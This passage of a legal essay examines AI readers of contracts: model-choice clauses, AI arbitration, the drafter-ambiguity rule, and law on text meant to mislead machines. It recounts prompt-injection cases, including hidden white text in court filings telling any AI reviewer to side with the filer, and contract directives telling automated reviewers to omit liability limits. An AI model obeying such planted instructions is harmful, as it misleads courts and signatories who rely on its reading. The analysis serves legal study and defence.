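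A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Six of the 28 labels that GPT-6 Astra never changed were wrong all twelve times, and asking again cannot correct such errors. In a follow-up with four other systems, taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

If a model gives the same answer however a litigant asks, trying more prompts after a dispute begins gains the litigant little. But the model's mistakes are also easier to predict, so choosing the model in advance becomes more valuable. Zhang and colleagues found that models err in different directions. On 93 further agreements, Jev, a low-cost system that selects from fixed answers, was right 92% of the time when the agreement contradicted the statement being checked, but only 60% when the agreement didn't mention the subject. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 66% and 85%.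 The first score for each model is rough because only 13 statements were contradicted. Still, a drafter that expects to argue that its contract is silent on a subject would have reason to prefer Sonnet, since in most of the mistakes Jev kept repeating, it found an answer in an agreement that gave none.

### The case for naming a model in the contract

Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties make these choices when they sign. Their "choice of model" clause would name the model, the procedure for prompting it, and the harness, which is the setup used to deploy the model, including its tools, settings and access to information. In the simplest version, any dispute about a missing or ambiguous term would go first to a named model "or any successor". A more elaborate clause could appoint a panel of models, require tests with different prompts, or reserve some questions for a court.

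Arbel and Hoffman expect clauses on AI interpretation to appear if courts begin to accept AI readings as evidence, because parties already draft around other rules of litigation. Forum clauses, for example, decide where a lawsuit takes place, and merger clauses limit what the parties can later prove about their negotiations. Arbel and Hoffman concede that courts might hesitate to enforce a clause that selects a method of interpretation, but respond that contracts have long borrowed meaning from outside sources. Derivatives contracts use definitions from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, and some agreements name Merriam-Webster as the dictionary for undefined words. In 1893, the US Supreme Court treated the rules of the New York Cotton Exchange as part of contracts made there.

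This is a good argument when two companies bargain over the clause. Each can test the model on likely disputes before signing and object if it dislikes the answers. A clause that fixes one prompt also prevents the search described above. In the example where one prompt in five helps the vendor, fixing the prompt cuts the vendor's chance of a helpful answer from 89% back to 20%.

Neither company has to trust the model completely. Arbel and Hoffman recommend treating disagreement within a panel of models as a reason for ordinary argument in court. They also want the clause to specify how to combine the models' answers and what happens in a tie, since their own panel of six reached no strict majority on eight of 119 contracts.

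### When only one side wrote the clause

The comparison with a dictionary is weaker for a standard form contract. A customer can look up a word in Merriam-Webster before she signs, but she can't check how a model will interpret the contract in a dispute that hasn't happened yet.

The vendor can test several models on its form and name the one that reads it most favourably. If results vary as much between models as they did between wordings in the earlier example, choosing the best of five models would raise the chance of a favourable reading from 0.55 to about 0.67 with the same wording. If the vendor also tried twenty wordings on each model, it would have a hundred combinations, and the best would have about a 0.80 chance of a favourable reading if they varied independently.

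The vendor can also gain an advantage through the prompt. A clause might instruct the model to decide whether the contract *clearly* requires the vendor to pay, which would resolve every doubt in the vendor's favor. Arbel and Hoffman note that a model whose harness gives it web access may find information about the parties and their dispute. If the clause allows web access, the vendor could influence the model's reading after signing by editing its help pages.

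Arbel and Hoffman mainly have in mind commercial parties that can bargain over the clause and spread its cost across many deals. They also defend using models to fill gaps in consumer contracts, though they accept that the answers may benefit firms. The usual alternative is to ask what consumers reasonably expect, which means relying on a judge's hunch or an expensive survey, and consumers may have learned to expect terms that favour firms. These problems support letting a court consult a model about a consumer contract, but they don't show that the firm should choose the model. A court could consult a model and still ignore the firm's choice of which one to use.

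Naming a model could still help the weaker party by letting outsiders check its output. If the clause specifies a publicly available model, the exact settings and a neutral question, a consumer organisation could run the same test as the vendor and publish the results. Outsiders may be unable to check anything if the vendor runs the named system itself.

### When the named model disappears

Many contracts last longer than AI models. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that a clause naming a model without a version should include later versions, as often happens when a contract refers to industry rules that both parties know will change. Parties who want the model to stay as it was at signing would have to say so. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a leading drafting manual takes the opposite view of undated references.

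If the Famiglio agreement had named davinci-003 "or any successor", Jennie would have received $1.5 million less because OpenAI replaced that model. Davinci-003's answers favoured the second petition, but those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, favoured the first.

Freezing the version avoids this only if the model still exists. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off, leaving the clause with nothing to refer to. Both parties could keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and run it when a dispute arises. They should still specify how many times to run it, because research that Arbel and Hoffman cite found that accuracy could vary by up to 15% across identical requests, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

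Freezing the model version in a standard form can also hurt the customer, because if the vendor tuned its wording to that model, it keeps the advantage for the life of the contract. Allowing updates might remove that advantage, but then neither party can check at signing how a future model will interpret the agreement. The customer would probably be safest with a clause that lets her reject the model's interpretation and go to court.

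### AI arbitration in practice

A contract can also send disputes to a forum that has already chosen the model and written the prompts. The best-documented example is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution had used to generate awards. In May 2026 it was still limited to documents-only construction disputes, but Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reported that the AAA planned to add other kinds of dispute later that year.

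Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and the respondent has ten business days to accept the process. Both sides then submit arguments and evidence, which the AI summarises. After the parties comment on the summaries, the AI drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The AI selects this arbitrator from the Association's list, though a party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias.

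The parties don't write the prompts for the AAA's AI arbitrator, so they can't shop among them. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the system uses "structured legal prompt libraries", and the rules allow the AAA or the human arbitrator to direct the AI during a case. But the rules don't require the AAA to show the parties the prompts, so a party who suspects that a prompt was slanted may have no way to check.

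Parties can still experiment with their own submissions. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give one party a private, non-binding decision. Dechert suggests that parties test their documents on it and write submissions "with AI readability in mind". A party can consult something close to its future decision-maker before filing, which would be improper with a human arbitrator. If the AAA allows repeated runs, a company with many similar disputes could test different versions of its argument and keep the best. The real case would be less predictable, because the other side would respond and the human arbitrator could disagree with the AI's draft.

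The respondent's right to refuse the AI Arbitrator is an important protection. If the contract already requires AAA arbitration and the respondent refuses the AI, the AAA moves the case to its ordinary process and refunds the claimant's fee. An AAA representative told a Mayer Brown webinar that "no one can force you to do it". The rules are less clear about a contract that names the AI Arbitrator in advance. One provision treats agreement to the AI Arbitrator as agreement to the rules, while another lets a respondent who does not agree go to ordinary arbitration. Only the AAA may interpret the rules, so a weaker signatory would depend on the AAA's interpretation.

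Consumer and employment disputes were outside the AI Arbitrator's scope in May 2026, but the rules cover "all two-party disputes" on the AAA's platform, so their wording would not prevent an expansion. Other providers could also write rules under which signing the contract counts as final consent to an AI decision. A provider that relies on companies to name it in their forms would have a financial reason to choose a system those companies like. To find out whether consumer or employment contracts already name an AI forum, researchers would have to search actual forms, and the securities filings they often use contain mostly commercial agreements.

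The value of human review depends on how closely the arbitrator checks the draft. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), Omer Er, a partner at the law firm Michelman & Robinson, says the arbitrator must edit actively and not become a "passive endorser". He also expects losing parties to challenge awards on the ground that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision.

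A party may also face an AI reader that its contract doesn't mention. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, filed in a California federal court in 2025, the petitioner alleged that a human arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write parts of an award. Arbel and Hoffman report that the court dismissed the petition that December for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the allegation was true or would have justified setting the award aside.

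## Does the rule that ambiguity counts against the drafter still work with an AI reader?

*Contra proferentem* helps a policyholder only if someone decides that the insurer's wording is ambiguous. If a judge relies on an AI model for that decision, an insurer that can get the model to judge the wording clear can prevent the rule from applying.

### How the rule operates

A court first asks whether the term is ambiguous, which in American law usually means that a reasonable person could read it in more than one way. If it is not, the court enforces the one reasonable meaning and the rule does not apply. If it is, the court usually consults other aids, such as the rest of the contract, the negotiations and the customs of the trade. It chooses the meaning that favours the party who did not draft the term only if doubt remains.

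Under section 206 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court choosing among reasonable meanings "generally" prefers the one that operates against the party who supplied the words. The official comment explains that drafters look after their own interests, are more likely to know where the wording is uncertain, and may even leave it obscure so that they can choose a meaning later. Article 5 of EU Directive 93/13, on unfair terms in consumer contracts, is stricter. Businesses must write their terms in plain, intelligible language, and if there is doubt about a term, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails. American insurance law often comes close to this, with many courts going straight from finding an exclusion ambiguous to finding that the policy covers the loss, though some hear other evidence first.

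Lawyers disagree about whether the rule is a last resort or a protection for people who sign standard forms. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), an employee sought class arbitration under a form his employer had written, and a lower court resolved the form's ambiguity against the employer. The US Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, and the majority treated the rule as a last resort for when a court can't tell what the parties meant. Those who see the rule as a protection argue that only the drafter could have removed the doubt, so courts should rule against the drafter even if its reading is somewhat more likely.

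This disagreement matters more when a court can consult a language model, because a model nearly always gives an answer. A judge who treats the rule as a last resort could use the model as one of the aids to try first. If the model gives the drafter's reading a 60% chance of being right, the judge can declare the doubt resolved and never apply the rule.

### A small shift across a threshold

Suppose a home insurance policy excludes damage by "surface water". A neighbour's swimming pool bursts, the water runs across the lawn into the policyholder's basement, and she claims $100,000. The court asks an AI reader many times whether the exclusion applies, and 60% of the answers are yes. The court treats a term as clear only if at least 80% of the answers agree, so it finds the exclusion ambiguous and awards her the money.

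The insurer then adds a background statement to its form and changes some wording elsewhere in the policy. None of the new text mentions pools, but the same reader now answers yes 95% of the time. The court calls the exclusion clear, so the next policyholder with the same loss gets nothing.

All these numbers are assumptions. Let *p* be the share of answers that favour the insurer and *t* the point at which the court calls the term clear. The insurer wins if *p* ≥ *t*. If the court simply chose the likelier meaning, the insurer would win whenever *p* exceeded 0.5, so the rule makes a difference only when *p* lies between 0.5 and *t*. If the judge uses the model as an aid to resolve the ambiguity, that protection disappears:

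| Answers favouring the insurer | Protective rule, clear at 80% | Last resort, model used as an aid |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Policyholder wins | Policyholder wins |
| 60% | Policyholder wins | Insurer wins |
| 79% | Policyholder wins | Insurer wins |
| 95% | Insurer wins | Insurer wins |

The insurer only needs to get past the 80% threshold, not to 95%. If courts divided losses in proportion to the split, a shift from 79% to 81% would cost the policyholder $2,000. With the threshold, the same shift costs her the whole $100,000. A framing cue that raised the log-odds by 1 would be enough to move a 60% reading past the threshold, to just over 80%.

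Sometimes the insurer deserves to win after revising a policy. If the new wording makes clear to people that pool water counts as surface water, the rule has worked, because it gave the drafter a reason to write clearly. The problem arises when a revision moves the model's split to 95–5 but leaves human readers divided 60–40. How often this could happen depends on how closely a model's split follows human disagreement.

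### What the model's split measures

Arbel and Hoffman (2024) tried several ways of measuring ambiguity. For the *Trident* loan, the models gave the borrowers' reading an average score of 41. Arbel and Hoffman took this as a sign that the note was unambiguous, since the dominant reading went against the borrowers. But they had asked whether the note was "reasonably susceptible" to the borrowers' reading, and a score of 41 could also meet that test. They accept that the models don't settle this, and that whether a 20% reading counts as reasonable may depend on who reads the words that way.

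The score is also text that the model predicts. When Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to complete a rating out of 100 without telling it what to rate, five numbers (50, 0, 10, 90 and 60) together had about a 45% chance of appearing. Arbel and Hoffman warn that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence. They suggest comparing scores across questions instead of taking any one score literally, which a court has to do if it applies a fixed threshold.

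Arbel and Hoffman tested three models on a dispute between Duke Ellington's heirs and the record company EMI. A 1961 contract split royalties equally after deducting fees charged by foreign intermediaries, and it bound EMI and any "other affiliate". EMI later began using its own foreign affiliates and deducted their fees too. New York's highest court held that "other affiliate" unambiguously meant affiliates that existed in 1961. Arbel and Hoffman put 20 versions of the yes-or-no question to each model, ten times each, and the most common answer was that the phrase included later affiliates. That answer would have helped the side arguing for ambiguity.

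Judges would benefit from such a check. Arbel and Hoffman describe an experiment by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson in which laypeople and judges both overestimated how many others would share their reading of a contract. Judges also overestimated how often other judges would agree with them. After Hurricane Katrina, a federal district court found the word "flood" ambiguous, but the appeals court found it clear. In a separate case, a Louisiana appeals court also found the word ambiguous, but the state's supreme court reversed.

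But a model's repeated answers are not a poll. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, quoted by Grimmelmann and colleagues, compare them to one person's answers to the same question asked again and again. Chance can also decide a close case. If a model has a 78% chance of giving a particular answer each time, that answer will make up 80% or more of 200 independent responses about a quarter of the time.

Technical choices can change the result too. Arbel and Hoffman's Katrina test, which favoured the insurers, compared models' numerical representations of the flood clause with those of various causes of flooding. Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and terms, but changed the reference point for the comparison and the method of scaling the results. One change weakened the finding, the other made the test fail its own quality check, and making both changes reversed the finding.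 They reported that the original code cost about $50 to run, so a litigant could easily try all four versions.

Purushothama and colleagues compared models directly with people by fitting a straight line that relates GPT-4's probabilities to the share of people who thought the insurance covered each loss. Let Δ be GPT-4's probability for "covered" minus its probability for "not covered". They report a slope of 0.26 and an even human split at Δ = −0.25, which gives

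share of people saying "covered" ≈ 0.565 + 0.26Δ.

When GPT-4 is certain that the policy does not cover the loss, Δ is −1 and the formula gives about 0.30, which means about three people in ten would still say "covered". If the threshold for clarity is 80% agreement, the exclusion would be clear based on the model's answers but ambiguous based on people's.

This is only a rough average from an old model, and Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating a model's word probabilities as confidence. A single threshold also can't mean the same thing for every model, since GPT-4's probabilities for "covered" ran from 0 to 1, while those of a small Mistral model stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how models handle questions about language, reports that leading models are less sensitive to the form of a question than small ones, but can still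 give implausible answers when they have to choose between yes and no.

### Whose usual meaning?

Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that models lean towards majority readings because training rewards them for predicting the most probable text. Companies that use standard forms write much of the contract text a model could learn from, while few policyholders write down what they understood a clause to mean. In Arbel and Hoffman's later masking experiment, models did much better when the hidden clause followed the normal rule than when it reversed it, which shows how strongly they can favor the usual term.

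In two of their insurance examples, a model's reading was less favourable to policyholders than the court's decision. One concerned a fertiliser company whose burglary policy paid only if the burglar left visible marks made by tools, explosives, electricity or chemicals. A burglar got into its warehouse and left only tyre tracks in the mud. The Iowa Supreme Court held that refusing to pay would defeat the company's reasonable expectations. GPT-4 predicted that most policyholders would expect to need some evidence of forced entry. But the prompt quoted the insurer's clause and asked what policyholders would expect "under these terms", so the insurer's wording may have shaped the prediction.

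The other example involved burst water mains. Louisiana's supreme court had held that a flood exclusion did not apply to them, but Arbel and Hoffman found in the 2023 draft of their paper that such events looked linguistically like any other flood.

Two examples don't establish a general bias, and the Ellington result went against the company. A preference for the usual term can even hurt a drafter whose exclusion is unusually harsh, because the model may read the exclusion as milder than it is. The preference should mainly help industries whose members use the same form. The policy wording in the Katrina litigation, for instance, came from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body.

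Arbel and Hoffman also point out that a model may have learned from events after the parties signed, including court decisions about the same contract. Katrina may have strengthened the association between "levee" and "flood". If an industry wins an important case, later models may treat the winning interpretation as ordinary English, and policyholders may find it harder to show that the wording is ambiguous.

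### Do models apply the rule unprompted?

There seems to be no published test of whether a model applies *contra proferentem* when the prompt doesn't mention it. Purushothama and colleagues used insurance disputes, where the rule matters most, but they asked how ordinary speakers would understand a word, which doesn't involve the rule.

*Speaking of Language* suggests investigating whether judges' rules of interpretation reflect how people actually use language. Some might, such as the rule that a general word at the end of a list covers only things similar to the items before it. *Contra proferentem* is different because it decides which party loses when the wording is ambiguous. A model that predicts only what people mean by a word would have no basis for applying it. But models are also trained on legal texts, so they may apply the rule when asked who should win.

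Researchers could test whether a model applies the rule by using insurance clauses that human readers disagree about. They would tell the model in some runs that the insurer wrote the policy and in others that the policyholder's broker did, then ask who should win. A model that applies the rule should change its answer in some cases. The test should also include clear clauses, because a model that favours policyholders on those too may just be sympathetic to them. Another version could add common boilerplate that bars construing the contract against its drafter, to see whether the model follows that instruction even in a consumer form.

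The rule can also fail before a dispute reaches court. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model may give a single meaning for words that legitimately have several. It argues that people often treat a model's reply as the final answer, whereas they might treat another person's opinion as a starting point. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens with contracts. But if the policyholder in the pool example asks her assistant whether she is covered and it just answers "no", she may never make the claim. A better assistant would tell her that the exclusion is doubtful and that the doubt may count in her favour.

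### Possible repairs

Courts could judge ambiguity by how human readers understand the term. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz have proposed using surveys to interpret contracts, mainly consumer forms. An insurer could still test its wording on people beforehand, but it would then have to make the wording clear to them, which the rule is meant to encourage.

Surveys are expensive, though, and few people will read a twenty-page policy carefully for a small payment. Purushothama and colleagues had about 30 human answers per dispute. With a 60–40 split, a sample that small has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 people. Some respondents might also ask a chatbot. Arbel and Hoffman cite an estimate that 33–46% of workers on one online platform used language models for their tasks. In 2024 they knew of no court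 that had allowed survey evidence to determine a contract's meaning.

Courts could instead treat disagreement among models as evidence of ambiguity. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses entropy to measure disagreement between interpreters of a rule. If a share *pᵢ* of interpreters chooses meaning *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 95–5 split has 0.29. The paper proposes testing whether refining a rule reduces its entropy. But an insurer that tunes its form to the models also reduces entropy, so low entropy doesn't show that the drafting was honest.

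Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), five models answered nine questions about claims under an insurance policy. Each scored 78% in all ten trials, and all of them missed the same two questions. The models are older and the test was small, but a court that measured ambiguity by disagreement among these models would have found none on the two questions they all got wrong. A safer rule would treat disagreement as evidence of ambiguity but not treat agreement as evidence of clarity. The court would also have to choose the models, or the policyholder could keep looking for one that disagreed.

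Under a clear-statement rule, a court would not have to measure probabilities. If a term removes a right, the court would ask whether the operative text expressly says so. In the pool example, the insurer would have to state that the exclusion covers water escaping from a pool or other man-made structure, and a 95% score that depended on a recital would not be enough.

The main objection is that a term can be explicit and still surprise the person who signs it. The burglary policy plainly required visible marks, but the insurer put this requirement in the definition of burglary, where the Iowa court thought no policyholder would expect an exclusion. A clear-statement rule would therefore need to cover where a term appears as well as what it says. Courts would also have to decide which terms remove rights, because a definition can do so as effectively as an exclusion. If they applied the rule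 too broadly, contracts would become longer and even fewer people would read them.

Courts could also construe text addressed to a machine against its author. This would discourage review directives, but a drafter may have harmless reasons to address an AI reader, such as asking it to report the contract's effective date. Under a fairer rule, courts would ignore such text when deciding whether a term is ambiguous, and read it against the drafter only if it would reduce the other party's rights. Neither rule would cover a framing cue or a carefully chosen synonym, because these aren't visibly addressed to anyone.

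The court could also test the exclusion without any recitals or commentary. If removing them moved the model's split from 95–5 to 60–40, the exclusion would count as ambiguous. But the court couldn't remove a definition, because a definition is supposed to change how people read the term. If the insurer had tuned the definition, the court would need human readers to find out whether the exclusion had become clearer to people or only to the model.

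## What does the law do about text written to mislead a machine?

Courts have begun to punish people who hide instructions to AI readers in court filings, but no published decision seems to concern such an instruction in a contract. A signatory whose AI reader misled her would have to rely on older rules about fraud, surprise and unfair terms, which judges and legislators wrote with human readers in mind.

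### Hidden text in a Connecticut lawsuit

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued a healthcare company, New York Bariatric Group, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default (a ruling against a defendant who fails to respond in time), although the clerk had already refused him one. According to extracts from the court's decision in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the motion contained tiny white text below the heading and at the end. The text was an instruction to any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to help reverse the clerk's refusal. Part of the instruction also appeared in a second filing.

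Accounts differ on who found the hidden prompt in Elliott's filing. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court, who noticed more white space than in Elliott's other filings. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) credits the judge, Walter Spader, who was reading the docket on paper. In both accounts, a person noticed the odd layout without detection software.

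Spader called a hearing and warned the parties on 31 July about concealing text. Elliott then hid more text on 3 and 4 August, this time a greeting, some nonsense and a link to a video, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026).

Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some orders had consisted of the single word "denied", so he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He blamed the second instruction on a copying mistake and called the later messages jokes. He also told 404 Media that the instruction could do no harm, because either the court had no AI reader and nobody would ever find it, or the court had one and the audit would reveal it. He didn't mention that an AI reader might obey the instruction and help him win. An honest auditor could have asked for an unusual word in the output, which would reveal the AI reader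 without favouring either side.

In his decision of 6 August, Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one party contacts the judge privately and the other side can't answer, and to sending an automated agent to talk secretly to a juror. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He imposed a sanction anyway, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

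Connecticut had adopted court rules on AI only months earlier, but they deal with unreliable output, such as invented citations. Spader relied instead on the good-faith certification that accompanies every filing and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. Spader imposed no fine, and the law firm Alston & Bird attributes the narrow sanction to Elliott's lack of a lawyer. Elliott objected that a clerk may scan a paper filing, so faint grey text could still reach software. He is right, although white text would not show up in print.

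404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters then asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed one and ignored it. This was a single trial, but it fits Wanjura and colleagues' finding that models that resist an injection rarely mention it unless asked.

### The Parauapebas ruling

Spader found no American precedent and cited a Brazilian one, which he translated with Google's Gemini. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for overtime, other payments and recognition of his employment. The worker's two lawyers had put an instruction in white text in the complaint. It told any AI to contest the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other instructions it received.

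The court found the text while running the document through its own AI system, according to the translated ruling in Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar in another Brazilian state, gives a fuller account in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. He identifies the system as Galileu, which Brazil's labour courts share, but says the court found the text after noticing anomalies in the document. Neither account makes clear whether Galileu raised an alert or a person spotted the text in its output.

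The court fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000, and reported them to the state bar and the regional court's disciplinary office. Brazilian procedural law normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but the judge decided that this protection covers legitimate advocacy and not sabotage. He did not punish the client, who had not helped write the document. He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the text, even though the defendant never responded and nobody showed that the instruction had affected anything. The bar later suspended the lawyers for 30 days, according to *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (Estado de Minas, 2026), an article that also promotes a detection product.

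Defendants contest claims, so the instruction would have suited an AI tool used by the employer's lawyer at least as well as one used by the court. Parauapebas is therefore the closer of the two cases to a contract setting, where one private party tries to mislead the other's AI tool. However, the fine went to the federal government, so an employer whose lawyer had filed a weak defence because of the hidden text would have needed a separate claim to recover its loss.

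Neither case involved a powerful company imposing its form on someone weaker. Elliott was an individual suing a business, and the Brazilian lawyers represented a worker. More Brazilian cases followed within months:

- In June, a judge in Paraíba fined a lawyer about R$32,800, as reported in PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The bar in Rondônia suspended another lawyer during an investigation, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026).
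- A labour appeal court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, found a hidden order to grant every request at the end of a worker's appeal. It imposed a fine and called for disciplinary and criminal inquiries.
- On 25 September, two justices of Brazil's Supreme Court voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first such case, according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. The lawyer admitted the tactic and said anguish had driven him to it.
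- By 1 October one of those justices, Alexandre de Moraes, had fined a defence lawyer R$5,000, as Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported. The Supreme Court's own security system had found the command in the header of a filing, according to Bernardes (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*.

Cases involving stronger parties have begun to appear too. Estado de Minas reports that another high court fined a municipality 10% of the value of the case over white text in its appeal, and that a São Paulo labour court fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction to dismiss the claim in a defence document.

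### Why these rulings do not carry over to contracts

Spader objected to the secrecy, writing that Elliott had been free to address an AI reader in "plain, visible words that everyone could see and answer". A review directive printed in black in section 14 of a contract meets that standard, so his objection applies to white text but not to most of Heimann and colleagues' catalogue.

Both courts also punished attempts, which they could do because they supervise what people file with them. Nobody supervises private contracts that way. If a vendor's directive fails, the customer has usually lost nothing and so has nothing to sue for. The vendor can put the directive in a million copies of its form and face claims only from customers who discover that it deceived them.

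A contract can later become a court exhibit. If the vendor files a copy that it knows contains hidden instructions, a judge could treat this much as Spader treated Elliott's motion. The customer could also file the contract without knowing what its text layer contains. The CIJMG (2026), an official centre of the Minas Gerais courts, describes prompt injection as inherently deliberate, and Estado de Minas reports that Brazil's higher courts have not accepted ignorance as an excuse, but those cases concerned lawyers' own petitions. If courts were as strict about exhibits, they would punish the customer the text was meant to deceive.

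### Misrepresentation

In a hypothetical case, a small firm's cloud-software contract limits the vendor's liability to three months' fees, or $3,000. Elsewhere, the contract contains a visible instruction for automated reviewers to leave limits on liability out of any summary. The firm's owner asks an AI reader for a summary, sees no limit in it and signs. A data breach caused by the vendor then costs her $200,000.

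Under section 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, she can cancel the contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation by the vendor induced her to sign and she was justified in relying on it. To recover damages for deceit, she would also have to prove that the vendor knew the statement was false, or made it without caring whether it was true, and that it caused her loss. Many American courts require clear and convincing evidence of fraud, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

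Her first difficulty is finding a false statement, because a directive is an order, which is neither true nor false. But under section 160, an action meant to keep someone from learning a fact is equivalent to asserting that the fact doesn't exist. The usual example is a seller who paints over a defect. Another example, from the official comment, is sending the other party to look for information where it can't be found. This closely resembles evidence capture, in which the drafter names a vague section as the only permitted source. The vendor would reply that it concealed nothing, because the limit is printed in the contract.

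She could also argue that the false statement reached her through the AI reader. Section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers a fraudulent misrepresentation made to a third person if the speaker intends, or has reason to expect, that its substance will reach the victim and influence her decision. If she had hired a translator and the vendor had falsely told him that the contract contained no limit on liability, the vendor would be liable once the translator passed this on. A language model is not a legal person, so a court would have to decide whether section 533 applies by analogy. The court might do better to treat the model as an instrument, like a car's odometer. Courts regard turning back an odometer as a misrepresentation by the seller, even though the buyer reads the false number from the dashboard.

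A false scope claim is easier to fit into these rules than a directive. If the vendor writes that lawyers for both sides have confirmed there is no limit on liability, when no lawyer has, that is a false statement of fact. But if the limit appears three pages later, the vendor will argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a statement that the same document contradicts. A true claim, such as one about a side letter that exists, is not a misrepresentation unless an omission makes it misleading, in which case the law treats it as false.

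Most framing cues give the other party no legal claim. Calling the limit "reasonable" is an opinion, and a party generally can't claim to have relied on the other side's opinion of its own terms unless there is a relationship of trust or a large gap in expertise. "Most vendors in this market use the same limit" is closer to a statement of fact, and the customer could try to disprove it with a survey of other contracts. If the statement is true, she has no claim, even if it swayed her AI assistant.

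The vendor's silence may also matter. Section 161 treats a party's silence as a false assertion when that party knows that speaking up would correct the other's mistake about what a document contains. If a vendor has tested its form and found that popular assistants omit the limit, it knows that many customers will be mistaken. Whether that amounts to knowing that a particular customer was mistaken is an open question.

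### Proving that the wording made the difference

AI readers also leave things out without anyone's encouragement, so the customer has to show that the vendor's sentence caused the omission. Let *q₀* be the share of summaries that omit the limit when the sentence is absent, and *q₁* the share when it is present. If the sentence never causes a model to mention a limit that it would otherwise have left out, the share of omissions due to the sentence is

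(*q₁* − *q₀*) / *q₁*.

This is above one half only if *q₁* is more than double *q₀*. Some American courts use the same doubling rule in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where no one can tell which cases of a disease the chemical caused. The first two rows of the table use made-up figures. The third uses the earlier example of a framing cue that cut the chance of a warning from 50% to 27%.

| Wording | Misleading output without it | With it | Share caused by the wording |
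|---|---|---|---|
| Directive that a weak model obeys | 10% | 60% | 83% |
| Directive that a strong model mostly resists | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Framing cue on a close question | 50% | 73% | 32% |

If a thousand customers rely on AI readers in the third case, 730 get no warning, 230 of them because of the cue. Each of the 730 has only a 32% chance of being in that smaller group, so none can prove from these numbers alone that the cue was the reason they got no warning. Framing cues work best on close questions, where causation is also hardest to prove.

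A customer can make a stronger argument with evidence about her own case. If she kept the file, the prompt and the name of the model, an expert could run the review again with and without the sentence. If the model omitted the limit every time with the sentence and never without it, that would be strong proof. Few people keep such records, though, and the company that runs the model may have withdrawn it by the time of the lawsuit.

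Consumer-protection agencies avoid much of this problem. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, without proving that any particular person relied on it. Many American states have similar laws, some of which let consumers sue. Bush and Gray mention fraud and unfair competition among the claims that might be brought against non-lawyers who use prompt injection, but cite no case involving a contract.

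### Fraud about the document itself

Lawyers distinguish between deceiving someone about a deal and deceiving her about what she is signing. Under section 163 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a contract is void from the start if a misrepresentation about the document's nature or essential terms led someone to sign it, and she neither knew the truth nor had a reasonable opportunity to learn it. This helps the customer if the vendor has sold its right to her payments to a finance company, because the company can't enforce a void contract even if it didn't know about the deception.

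She would have to prove that she had no reasonable opportunity to discover the limit, and that argument normally fails if the clause was visible and in a language she reads. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow had broken her glasses and signed a deed without reading it. The deed transferred her house to someone who had led her to believe that it gave the house to her nephew. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held her to her signature.

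A signer has a better argument if she relies on an AI reader because she is blind or can't read the contract's language, or if her software showed her text that differed from the vendor's copy. But in most contracts with a review directive, the visible document is the one the parties signed.

### Unconscionable and unexpected terms

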